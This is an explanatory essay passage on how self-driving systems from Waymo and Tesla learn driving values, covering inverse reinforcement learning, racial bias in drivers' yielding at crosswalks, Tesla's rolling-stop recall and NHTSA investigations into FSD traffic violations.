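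ChauffeurNet's input showed other road users as boxes, which would have kept it from learning to yield by race directly. It could still have learned to yield differently in different neighbourhoods if their roads looked different on the map. Camera input gives a network more information about race, so the protection depends on a design choice that engineers made for other reasons.

Himmelreich is also concerned about scale. Suppose a slightly faster approach raises the chance of hitting someone by one in ten million at each crossing. A driver who passes 5,000 crossings a year would cause one extra collision every 2,000 years, while a fleet of 100,000 cars with the same habit would cause 50 a year. A hundred thousand human drivers with that habit would cause just as many, but one company sets the approach speed for the whole fleet and could change it with an update.

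The company may also have bad reasons for its choice. In the United States, damages after a death depend partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer could limit its liability by making its cars drive more carefully in rich areas. A dilemma survey would never reveal such a policy. Engineers could look for it by simulating the same crossing, with the same traffic, in different neighbourhoods.

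### Waymo's driver in 2025 and 2026

Waymo has since come to rely much more on learning and less on copying people. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Part of the model builds on Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. The large versions are too slow to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "student" versions.

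Waymo's driving software also learns by trial and error in simulation, where another model, called the Critic, gives it rewards and penalties. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives as new training data. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more miles of driverless driving, with more than 200 million by August 2026.

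A car that learns from its own corrected driving is less exposed to the drift that Ross and Bagnell described, because the data come from situations it gets into. Whoever decides what counts as a correction then makes the ethical judgement. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfortable braking among the Critic's criteria, but doesn't give their relative weights. A small change in the weight on comfort could affect how late the cars brake for pedestrians.

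Waymo still compares its robotaxis with human driving. Servan (2026) reports in *Waymo invente un "conducteur humain virtuel" pour tester ses voitures autonomes* that the company built a simulated careful human driver, called ReD, for this purpose.

A separate layer checks every path the driving model proposes. Waymo describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, which makes the system a hybrid. But the company also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. If a learned component decides whether a path breaks a limit, it could mistakenly allow one that does, so the limit would be less firm than a few lines of code that reject any speed over 50.

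The checks may also share blind spots. Waymo says that without a good Critic its driver would risk "grading its own homework", but the 2025 account says the driver, the Critic and the simulator are all built on the same underlying model. The part of that model that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them. If that part missed a child behind a parked van, the other components might too. Outside the car, Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before major software changes, as *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains.

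Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that strict standards would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. In 2025 Waymo reported more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. That result is evidence for the whole system, including its sensors and maps, so we can't tell from it how much the checking layer contributes.

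Checks based on physical limits and traffic laws also miss much of what Himmelreich worried about. A car could pass all of them and still yield a little less readily in one neighbourhood than in another.

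## Measuring how much drivers care about others

ChauffeurNet learned to copy where expert drivers went without learning why. A driver who slows down to let another car merge may be generous, or may just doubt that the other driver will wait. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues estimated how much weight drivers give to other people's interests. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers such motives from recorded behaviour.

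### One angle for each driver

The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. They write it as an angle, φ, and calculate how much a driver values an outcome as

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{own}} + \sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

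Here *r*<sub>own</sub> is how good the outcome is for the driver and *r*<sub>other</sub> is how good it is for the other person. At an angle of 0° only the driver's outcome counts, at 45° both outcomes count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. A driver with a negative angle prefers the other person to do worse.

Suppose that letting a car in costs a driver 2 seconds and saves the other driver 3, and that both care only about time. If the driver doesn't yield, nothing changes and *U* is zero. The driver therefore yields if

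$$-2\cos\varphi + 3\sin\varphi > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \tan\varphi > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

which means an angle above about 34°.

| Type of driver | Angle | Value of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | +3.00 | Yields |
| Prosocial | 45° | +0.71 | Yields |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.00 | Keeps going |
| Competitive | −45° | −3.54 | Keeps going |

An observer can estimate a driver's angle by working backwards from the driver's choices. A driver who yields here must have an angle above 34°. If the same driver later refuses to lose 2 seconds to save someone else 1 second, the angle must be below about 63°. Further choices narrow the range.

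The angle also predicts what drivers will do in situations that nobody recorded. It predicts that a driver at 50° will give up 4 seconds to save someone else 5, but not to save them 3. A copied path doesn't specify this trade-off, and nobody can look up in ChauffeurNet how much another driver's time is worth.

Engineers can also choose the angle for their own car. Schwarting and colleagues suggest it may be desirable to make a car prosocial, or to let it become more competitive when it has to merge. A regulator could read that setting and object to it. At 45° the car would minimise total delay regardless of who bears it, just as Goodall's formula ignores who bears the harm.

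### Ninety-two merges

Real drivers care about more than time, so the model's rewards combine several features, such as delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to find how much each feature matters. They assumed that drivers usually, but not always, do what they value most:

$$P(\text{actions}) \propto e^{G}$$

*G* is the total value of a series of actions over the next few seconds. In the model, a series worth 2 points more than another is about seven times as likely. The software adjusts the feature weights to make the recorded driving as probable as possible.

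The software then estimates each driver's angle. It predicts the path a driver would take at each of a range of angles, and gives more weight to the angles whose predicted paths are closest to the path the driver actually took. One driver's best move depends on the other's, so the software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. It updates the estimate as the cars move.

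Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges into congested traffic, from a US government dataset of driving on Highway 101. Their baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling the drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced prediction error by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle for that merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

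The angle clearly helped, but the 25% improvement was in squared distance, so the typical gap between the predicted and actual positions shrank by only about 13%. About a fifth of the improvement came from modelling the interaction, without the angle.

The success of the changing angle also makes the angle harder to interpret as a moral trait. In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked egoistic after two seconds and more prosocial after five, when they dropped back to open a gap. Once the other car had merged, the estimate returned to egoistic. People's characters don't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to describe what the driver was doing at that moment.

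The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged with, a statistically significant difference. This may be due more to the drivers' positions on the road than to the drivers themselves, since a merging driver is running out of road and the same person may be the one already in the lane on the next trip.

In a simulation where the other car's true angle was 80°, the estimate approached that value only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other. It was inaccurate before the merge and drifted away afterwards. Nobody knew the true angles of the drivers on the real highway, so the only evidence for those estimates is that they improved the predictions, and a model can predict well while being wrong about people's motives.

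### Many goals behind one manoeuvre

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the underlying problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is that many different goals can make the same behaviour the best choice. In the most extreme case, any behaviour is consistent with valuing nothing, because a person who values nothing has no reason to prefer one action over another.

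The yielding example has the same problem. When an observer sees one driver let another in, the angle they infer depends on what they assume the yielding driver wanted.

| Assumption about the driver | Driver's own reward for yielding | Angle needed to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Values time as much as the other driver does | −2 | Above 34° |
| Is in no hurry and values time half as much | −1 | Above 18° |
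| Values time fully, and also avoids a crash risk worth 3 seconds | +1 | Above −18° |

In the last row, even a mildly competitive driver would yield. A model that uses the same value of time for every driver will label relaxed drivers as generous and hurried ones as selfish.

*SocialTraj* (2025), which estimates drivers' angles in order to predict their paths, describes a real case in which a car travelling at about 16 metres per second starts to move into a lane where another car is doing about 7. After about a second it brakes hard, and the paper interprets the braking as a partial shift towards cooperation. But the driver also had a selfish reason to brake, which was to avoid a crash with the slower car.

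Some models are designed to separate a driver's personal goals from their concern for others. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) uses one set of numbers for personal goals and another for how cooperative the driver is. A related paper, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023), describes two hypothetical drivers whose only personal goal is to avoid the effort of braking and steering. When a car merges from a ramp, the egoistic driver carries on and the prosocial one slows down or changes lanes. Because the paper assumes that their personal goals are the same, the difference can be attributed to how much each driver cares about others. On a real road, an observer would have to estimate both the driver's goals and their concern for others from the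 same few seconds of movement.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects to using a single angle at all, because it records only the balance between concern for oneself and concern for others. The angle can therefore confuse a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own, with a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own. The paper also points out that drivers usually can't see what another driver is trying to achieve. They can care about that person's safety and comfort, but hardly about an appointment they don't know exists. In the yielding example, the driver may not know that the other car would save 3 seconds.

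Mathematical rules can make the software settle on one answer. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the goals that most clearly separate the observed behaviour from the alternatives. The exponential formula above belongs to another approach, maximum entropy, which chooses the goals that make the recordings most probable. This lets the software choose between explanations, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says it resolves the ambiguity. But maximum entropy can't show that drivers had the chosen goals, and it considers only the features the researchers put in.

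Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, under a maximum-entropy model, we can identify someone's goals by watching them pursue those goals in sufficiently different environments. For example, a driver's speed and braking on an empty road show how much they value their own time and comfort when nobody else is affected. Knowing this, we could infer much more from a merge about how much they care about others, but a few seconds of video of one merge don't show how the driver behaves on an empty road.

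### Learning from preferences

Researchers have since begun to learn driving goals from comparisons as well as from recordings. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) did so in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, so people can read it. The researchers used 1,429 comparisons that favoured shorter lap times to learn a fast style, and 118 of their own to learn aggressive and timid styles. They then trained new artificial drivers on the learned rewards. For the fast style, they fixed every weight except the one on progress. This leaves much less room for ambiguity, but only because the researchers had already chosen most of the reward themselves.

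The preferences sometimes come from a program rather than people. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving model first learns from expert drivers and rule-based scores. It then proposes paths, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model is trained further to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The researchers set the weights that balance driving style against safety. The programmed scores largely determine which paths the model learns to favour, although human driving influences which ones it proposes.

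*Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a car to one person's preferences. Its reward combines safety, efficiency and comfort, and the balance changes with the passenger's instructions and the traffic. A passenger in a hurry can shift the balance towards speed, though experts review the settings to keep the driving safe. Pedestrians waiting at the kerb give no instructions, and the reward has no separate term for the time they lose.

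### Whom drivers stop for

Himmelreich's concern that cars could copy drivers' uneven yielding has some experimental support. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) tested whether drivers treat Black and White pedestrians differently. They sent three Black and three White men to a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in downtown Portland, Oregon. The men were all in their twenties, had similar builds and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. They took turns stepping up to the kerb and waiting for a car to stop, while observers out of the drivers' sight counted the passing cars and timed the wait.

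The researchers analysed 88 crossings involving about 170 drivers. Their 2014 report gives the details:

| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that passed | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Average wait | 9.79 seconds | 7.40 seconds |
| First car stopped | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Two or more cars passed | 45.2% | 22.2% |

The difference for the first car was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Much of the gap therefore arose after one driver failed to stop, and the researchers suggest that the drivers behind may have copied that driver. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the road, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

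With only three men in each group, one man who looked less ready to cross could have affected 15 of the crossings, which makes later studies important. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, studied another Portland crossing before and after the city marked it. Before the marking, drivers rarely stopped for anyone, and the researchers found no clear racial difference. Afterwards, the first car stopped for White pedestrians 59% of the time and for Black pedestrians 49%. Waiting times no longer differed. But cars that stopped for a Black man did so past the line meant to keep them back 71% of the time, compared with 48% for a White man.

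*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour, Clark and colleagues, 2017) found that at a crosswalk in a high-income area of Las Vegas, more cars drove through while a Black woman was in the road than while a White woman was. The study used only one woman of each race, so it can't separate race from other differences between the two women. *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* (Haddad, Podnar and colleagues) avoided that problem by examining over 1,000 hours of video from two intersections in Austin, Texas. In 3,124 encounters where the law required drivers to yield, they were less likely to yield if the pedestrian was Black or Brown, male, or older. A study of ordinary traffic can't control for everything pedestrians do, but its video is much closer to the data that car companies collect.

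The studies conflict on which part of the encounter differs, but together they make it likely that recordings of American driving contain some unequal treatment by race.

### How a car could learn the pattern

A car can learn to slow less often for darker-skinned people even if its software has no variable for race. If the drivers it learns from did this, a network that copies them from camera images can predict their behaviour slightly better by responding to skin colour.

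A system like ChauffeurNet, which saw people only as boxes, could still learn part of the racial gap in yielding from location. In an invented example, drivers on every street yield to 55% of White pedestrians and 45% of Black ones. Two streets have equal numbers of pedestrians, but 80% are Black on the first street and 80% are White on the second. Drivers therefore yield 47% of the time on the first street and 53% on the second. A car that learned only these two rates would treat everyone on the same street alike, yet it would yield to 48.2% of Black pedestrians and 51.8% of White ones overall. Hiding race from the car would reduce the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.6.

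Inverse reinforcement learning could hide the pattern or reveal it. Schwarting and colleagues studied only cars, but suppose a driver has an angle of 50° towards White pedestrians and 25° towards Black ones. If a pedestrian were the one saving 3 seconds in the earlier example, this driver would stop only for the White pedestrian. A model that gives the driver a single angle might estimate it at about 37° and predict that the driver stops for both.

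Fitting a separate angle for pedestrians of each race would expose differences in how much drivers care about them. *Culturally-attuned AI* used a similar design with a cooking game. It trained separate agents on the play of Latino and White participants, then compared how highly the agents' learned rewards valued sharing. To do the same for pedestrians, engineers would have to record each pedestrian's race, which a company trying to avoid discrimination might refuse to do.

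Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed car inherited racial bias from recorded driving. The closest evidence comes from *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, in which Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models whether a car should stop. Most of the models were small, and the tests used only written scenes and still images.

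In the written scenes, the researchers changed only the description of the pedestrian. One model, Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text didn't mention gender, 61% when it called the pedestrian female and 10% when it called the pedestrian paralysed. GPT-4o's answers hardly varied. In the image tests, Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as having fair white skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin. Another model, SPHINX, stopped for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. The images differed in more than the pedestrian, and Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may have influenced these results.

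These tests show that such models can treat pedestrians unequally, but not that the models learned this from drivers. The models seem to differ from human drivers in how they treat disabled pedestrians. Most models stopped less often for some disabled pedestrians, whereas in an older experiment cited by Goddard and colleagues, drivers yielded more often to people carrying a cane.

A car could also treat people unequally because it fails to detect some of them. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* describes a test of eight pedestrian detectors that were less accurate for children and for people with darker skin. Changing what the car has learned about courtesy would not fix this.

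The most direct test would be to repeat the Portland experiment in a place where robotaxis operate. Researchers could do it from the pavement, without access to the company's software or data.

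## Tesla's stop signs, first programmed and then learned

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates, but requires a person in the driver's seat to supervise it. Until early 2022, some cars running FSD rolled through stop signs because engineers had written a feature that let them. In August 2023, a car rolled through a stop sign while running a new version of FSD that had learned from videos of human drivers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that version had no code to make it stop at stop signs.

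### Seven written conditions

Tesla introduced its "rolling stop" feature in October 2020. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions for using it:

- The feature was on in the car's FSD settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign.
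- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If even one condition failed, the car would stop completely.

The list amounts to a small ethical rule that let the car break the law to save a little time if it detected nobody who might be in danger. But if the cameras missed a cyclist, the car would treat the intersection as empty and roll into it at up to 2.5 metres per second. A full stop would have given the car more time to detect the cyclist, and the cyclist more time to react.

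NHTSA discussed the rolling-stop feature with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, but this is only weak evidence of safety because Tesla had first released it to a limited group of early users. A software update disabled the feature from early February. Later releases would also leave it out, according to Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*.

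### A version with no code for stopping

At the time of the recall, Tesla's engineers still wrote most driving rules by hand. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by the blogger Greenspun, describes the change that followed. The old software used hundreds of thousands of lines of code to apply rules such as stopping at red lights and not crossing double yellow lines. The new planner was a neural network that chose a path based on what people had done in similar situations. By early 2023, it had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars.

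Dhaval Shroff, an engineer at Tesla, said the company used data from people only "when they handled a situation well". Workers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The training set therefore combined data on how people drove with judgements about how well they drove. Passengers rate Uber drivers, so Musk's standard favours passengers, and a pedestrian waiting to cross might have graded some of the clips differently.

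In August 2023 Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto, California, in a car running version 12 of FSD. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that no one had programmed this version to slow for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at stop signs. At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted stop marker without stopping. At another, Musk had to intervene when it almost went through a red light.

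Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. If the version in the demonstration already had this training, the training had not fully worked.

The 0.5% figure is less clear than it sounds. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, it is the share of drivers who come to a complete standstill at *all* stop signs. That could describe people who nearly always stop. Suppose that every driver stops fully nine times out of ten, and that Tesla watched each of them at 50 signs. These numbers are invented, but they give the same result:

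$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

Only about 0.5% of these careful drivers would have a perfect record, yet a network that copied them would usually stop. If instead only 0.5% of stops were complete, the network would almost always roll through. Musk's remark that Tesla had to train the car specially suggests that its recordings included many rolling stops.

Version 12 began to reach ordinary customers in late January 2024. 42how's *End-to-End* reports that, for driving on city streets, Version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with a single network trained on millions of video clips.

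### Tesla's case for learned values

Elluswamy, by then Tesla's vice-president for AI, explained the change in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. Elluswamy said that Tesla used to prefer separate modules for perception and planning because they were easier to debug, but gave them up partly because "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, braking late for an obstacle makes the ride uncomfortable, while braking early makes it slow. The right moment depends on the speed and the situation, so no single setting suits every case.

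In another of Elluswamy's examples, a car on a two-way road can drive through a puddle or go around it by entering the oncoming lane. A programmer might give each option a penalty, say 2 for the puddle and 10 for the oncoming lane. The car would then always drive through the puddle, even if it was deep and the other lane was clearly empty. If the programmer swapped the penalties, the car would always go around, even on a blind bend.

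The programmer could make the penalty for entering the oncoming lane depend on how far ahead the car can see, and the penalty for driving through the puddle depend on its depth. Elluswamy argues that such adjustments never end, while a person looking at the scene knows at once what to do. The example shows that the rule is hard to write well, but not that it is impossible to write.

Elluswamy also argued that modules lose information. A perception module might pass on to the planner only that there are geese on the road. Whether the car should wait also depends on whether the geese are about to cross, which a single network can learn to predict from small cues in the video. In one of Tesla's clips, the car waited for a line of chickens to finish crossing, and in another it backed up and drove around geese that were standing still.

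In a post on X about the talk, Elluswamy argued that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", and that robots trained on people's behaviour pick up values "aligned with what humans value" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). He also wrote that it is easier to learn these values from data than to codify them (reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*).

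Tesla's handling of stop signs shows that drivers' behaviour is not a sufficient guide to human values, because the company trained the car out of the common habit of rolling through them. Drivers may roll through stop signs themselves and still want everyone else to stop, which is an example of Goodall's distinction between what people do and what they believe. A recording also captures only the driver's choice, not what pedestrians would have preferred.

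The argument works better for the puddle, because most drivers and onlookers would probably agree on what to do. When drivers' habits conflict with the law or other people's interests, someone has to decide which examples the car should learn from.

Tesla does not rely on imitation alone. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described the right action as the one that the human took "or whatever optimized the reward". Whoever designs that reward can decide how heavily to penalize a rolling stop relative to a few seconds of delay. This is again a written value, but it is written into the training process rather than the car.

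### Deleting a rule and changing the examples

In 2022, the software effectively contained an instruction to roll through a stop sign if all seven conditions held and to stop otherwise. Disabling the feature left only the instruction to stop. The change had a narrow effect, and engineers could confirm this by reading the code.

Outsiders could also check a good deal. They knew the conditions, the top speed and the software version that would remove the feature. They had to trust that Tesla's description matched the code, but a tester could drive an updated car up to a few quiet all-way stops that the old version would have rolled through and see whether it stopped.

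Version 12 had no rolling-stop instruction for engineers to delete. To stop a network from rolling through stop signs, engineers can remove clips of drivers who roll, add clips of drivers who stop, or give the full stops more weight in training. They can also penalise rolling in simulation. They then retrain the network and test whether the car still rolls. It is unclear which of these methods Tesla used.

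It is hard to choose examples that teach a network to stop fully. Suppose that only 5 of every 1,000 clips show a full stop. For full stops to make up half of the training weight, each one would have to count 199 times as much as each rolling stop. Tesla could instead collect more full stops, since Elluswamy says its fleet can produce 500 years of driving every day. But people may stop fully mostly when someone is crossing in front of them. A network trained on those clips could learn to stop for crossing traffic and still roll through empty intersections. Waymo's engineers similarly feared that their network would learn to stop from the wrong cue. To avoid this, Tesla would need clips of people stopping fully at empty intersections.

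Retraining can also disrupt the car's other behaviour, as Basl and Behrends warned. Software engineers call it a regression when something that used to work fails after an update. NHTSA noticed that Tesla often uses the word in its internal performance documents. The agency asked Tesla to define the term and explain how it measures regressions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), part of an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility.

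Tesla checks a new network by replaying old failures. A second network generates video of the original scene and changes it in response to what the driving network does. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the car had originally passed too close to a pedestrian, and in the replay the newer network moved away in time. The generated scene in the 2026 talk was missing a stop sign from the original. Elluswamy said the sign was not the important detail, since the pedestrian and their dog were there. That is reasonable for a test about pedestrians, but the same omission would ruin a test of whether the car stops at signs.

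An outsider can test a retrained car only by watching what it does. If a tester sees it make 300 full stops and no rolling ones, the true rate of rolling stops could still be about 1%, because a car with that rate has a 5% chance of making 300 full stops in a row. The result also applies only to signs like those in the test, and only until the next update. A programmed car needs road tests too, but its testers can aim them at the conditions written in its code, while nobody has a list of the circumstances in which a learned car might roll.

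The choice of examples can also make a car less likely to obey traffic laws. In 2024 Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers who labelled video for its driver-assistance software. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs forbidding U-turns or right turns on red. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*, the aim was for the car to "drive like a human, not a robot that's just following the rules". Quartz explains that the workers would therefore not train the system to obey those signs.

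These are workers' accounts of their instructions, not measurements of what the cars did, and the software may have learned about the signs in other ways. If the accounts are right, Tesla again decided to let the car break a traffic rule as people do, as it had with the rolling stop. The rolling stop was a named feature with seven conditions, and a regulator could ask Tesla to remove it. Tesla made the later decision through an instruction to workers, which nobody could read by examining the finished network. To learn as much about version 12 as the recall report revealed about the old feature, a regulator would need the grading instructions, the weight given to different clips and the results of tests at stop signs.

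### Fifty-eight reports of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency had 58 reports of possible violations, involving 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most came from drivers' complaints, and the rest from the media or from crash reports that companies must file.

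| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through a red light, moved off too early or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered or tried to enter lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints described more than one of these, so the rows overlap. In all six crash reports about red lights, the car drove into the intersection against the signal and hit other vehicles. Four of the crashes injured people. In some incidents, the car had stopped completely at the light before moving off.

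The agency focused on whether drivers had enough warning to step in. FSD's drivers are legally responsible for obeying traffic law, but they can hardly supervise a car that suddenly moves into an oncoming lane. Several drivers complained that the car had given no sign of what it was about to do.

By 3 December, complaints had grown from 44 to 62. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to explain what caused the violations, what warnings drivers received, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. This had to show how the system interpreted the traffic signals and lane markings, whether that interpretation was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. NHTSA also asked about every relevant software change and the reason for it.

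Tesla was slow to answer. It searched its records for words a driver might use to describe a violation, and the search returned thousands of unrelated items. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). NHTSA moved most of the deadlines from January to February, then granted further extensions. In early March, it gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, and later that month it gave the company until 17 April to finish its accounts of the crashes.

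Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations. Since then, the agency does not appear to have closed the investigation or moved it to the next stage, an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall. It did move its separate investigation into poor visibility to that stage. Tesla's answers about the traffic violations do not appear to be public.

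The public may never see all of them. In the visibility investigation, Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its answers confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla regularly has the details of FSD crashes redacted as confidential business information. They add that companies don't have to report traffic violations that cause no crash. A learned habit of rolling through stop signs could therefore continue for years and appear only in drivers' complaints. Hill and Parkinson also question how much the public can learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

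### What might have caused the violations

NHTSA does not attribute the violations to imitation of human drivers in any of its documents on them. In its December letter, it defines FSD to include the "data" that contribute to the system's performance, and its questions about causes are broad enough to cover training. But it does not ask which drivers the car learned from or how Tesla chose their clips.

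The investigation also covers all versions of FSD, so some of the incidents could involve software with hand-written rules. NHTSA asked for the version in each case, which would let it separate those incidents from the rest.

The simplest explanation for a car running a red light is that it misread the signal. Some drivers said their screen showed the wrong colour. The car might also have read the signal for a neighbouring lane, or relied on a map that conflicted with its camera images. Faded markings or a badly placed sign could explain some of the turns from the wrong lane. Glare and fog are also possible causes, but NHTSA is examining those in the visibility investigation, which concerns nine other crashes.

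Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. A habit copied from drivers in general should appear in many places, so the cluster suggests a local cause, such as an unusual arrangement of lights.

Imitation explains some of the alleged violations better than others. Many drivers roll through stop signs, but few stop at a red light, wait and then drive into crossing traffic. If copying contributed to the red-light incidents, the network more likely learned to respond to the wrong cue than copied a bad habit. For example, drivers often move off at the same moment as the car beside them, because both lights have turned green. A network that learned to follow the neighbouring car could set off when that car got a green arrow, even if the light for its own lane was still red, though nobody has shown that this happened.

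Entering the oncoming lane is harder to classify, because it is sometimes the right thing to do. Elluswamy gave the puddle talk about two weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation. A car that has learned when drivers cross the line also has to recognise when they would not, and it could get this wrong because of poor perception, the training examples or both.

The records NHTSA requested might not settle the question even if they are complete. In software with separate modules, an investigator can check what the perception module reported. If it reported green when the light was red, perception was at fault, and if it correctly reported red, the fault was in planning. Tesla's software no longer has this separation, according to Elluswamy. Its single network can still report the colour of a light, but it doesn't have to use that report to steer and accelerate. It could correctly display red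 while its steering and acceleration responded to something else. NHTSA did ask about conflicts between what the system displays and what it plans to do, which could at least reveal such cases.

To find out whether imitation was the cause, Tesla could search its training clips for drivers who did the same thing in similar places. It could then retrain the system without those clips and replay the incident, as Mbrice and colleagues did when they removed the human ratings. An outsider can't run this experiment without Tesla's data and computers.

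The same uncertainty surrounds a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's data show its driver-assistance system was on. The system could have been FSD or the more basic Autopilot. The fact that it was on does not explain why the car failed to stop, and it would be a mistake to blame the crash on human drivers' habit of rolling through stop signs.

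### Speeding near schools

The newest complaint is a petition, received by NHTSA on 23 September 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Some of these cars carry passengers without a human supervisor. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a review on 9 October that covers about 1,000 cars and four reports. Three of the reports are videos from social media, and none involves a crash. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that, as of 13 October, the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition. Granting it would lead to a full investigation.

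Anyone can film the behaviour the petition describes, but a video of a speeding car doesn't show why it is speeding. Drivers often exceed speed limits, so a network could have learned to speed from them. The car could also have misread the sign. Claims Journal mentions a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. School zones are particularly hard because the lower limit usually applies only at certain times or while a light is flashing, so a car could read the sign correctly and still be wrong about whether the limit was in force.

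The car's speed might help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the normal limit is 35 mph and the school limit is 20. A car that stays at 35 has probably missed the sign or classified the zone as inactive. If it slows to 25, it has evidently responded to the zone, and may have learned to treat the limit as loosely as many drivers do. But it would also slow to 25 if an engineer had written a rule allowing it to go 5 mph over the limit.

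## Driving models that state their reasons

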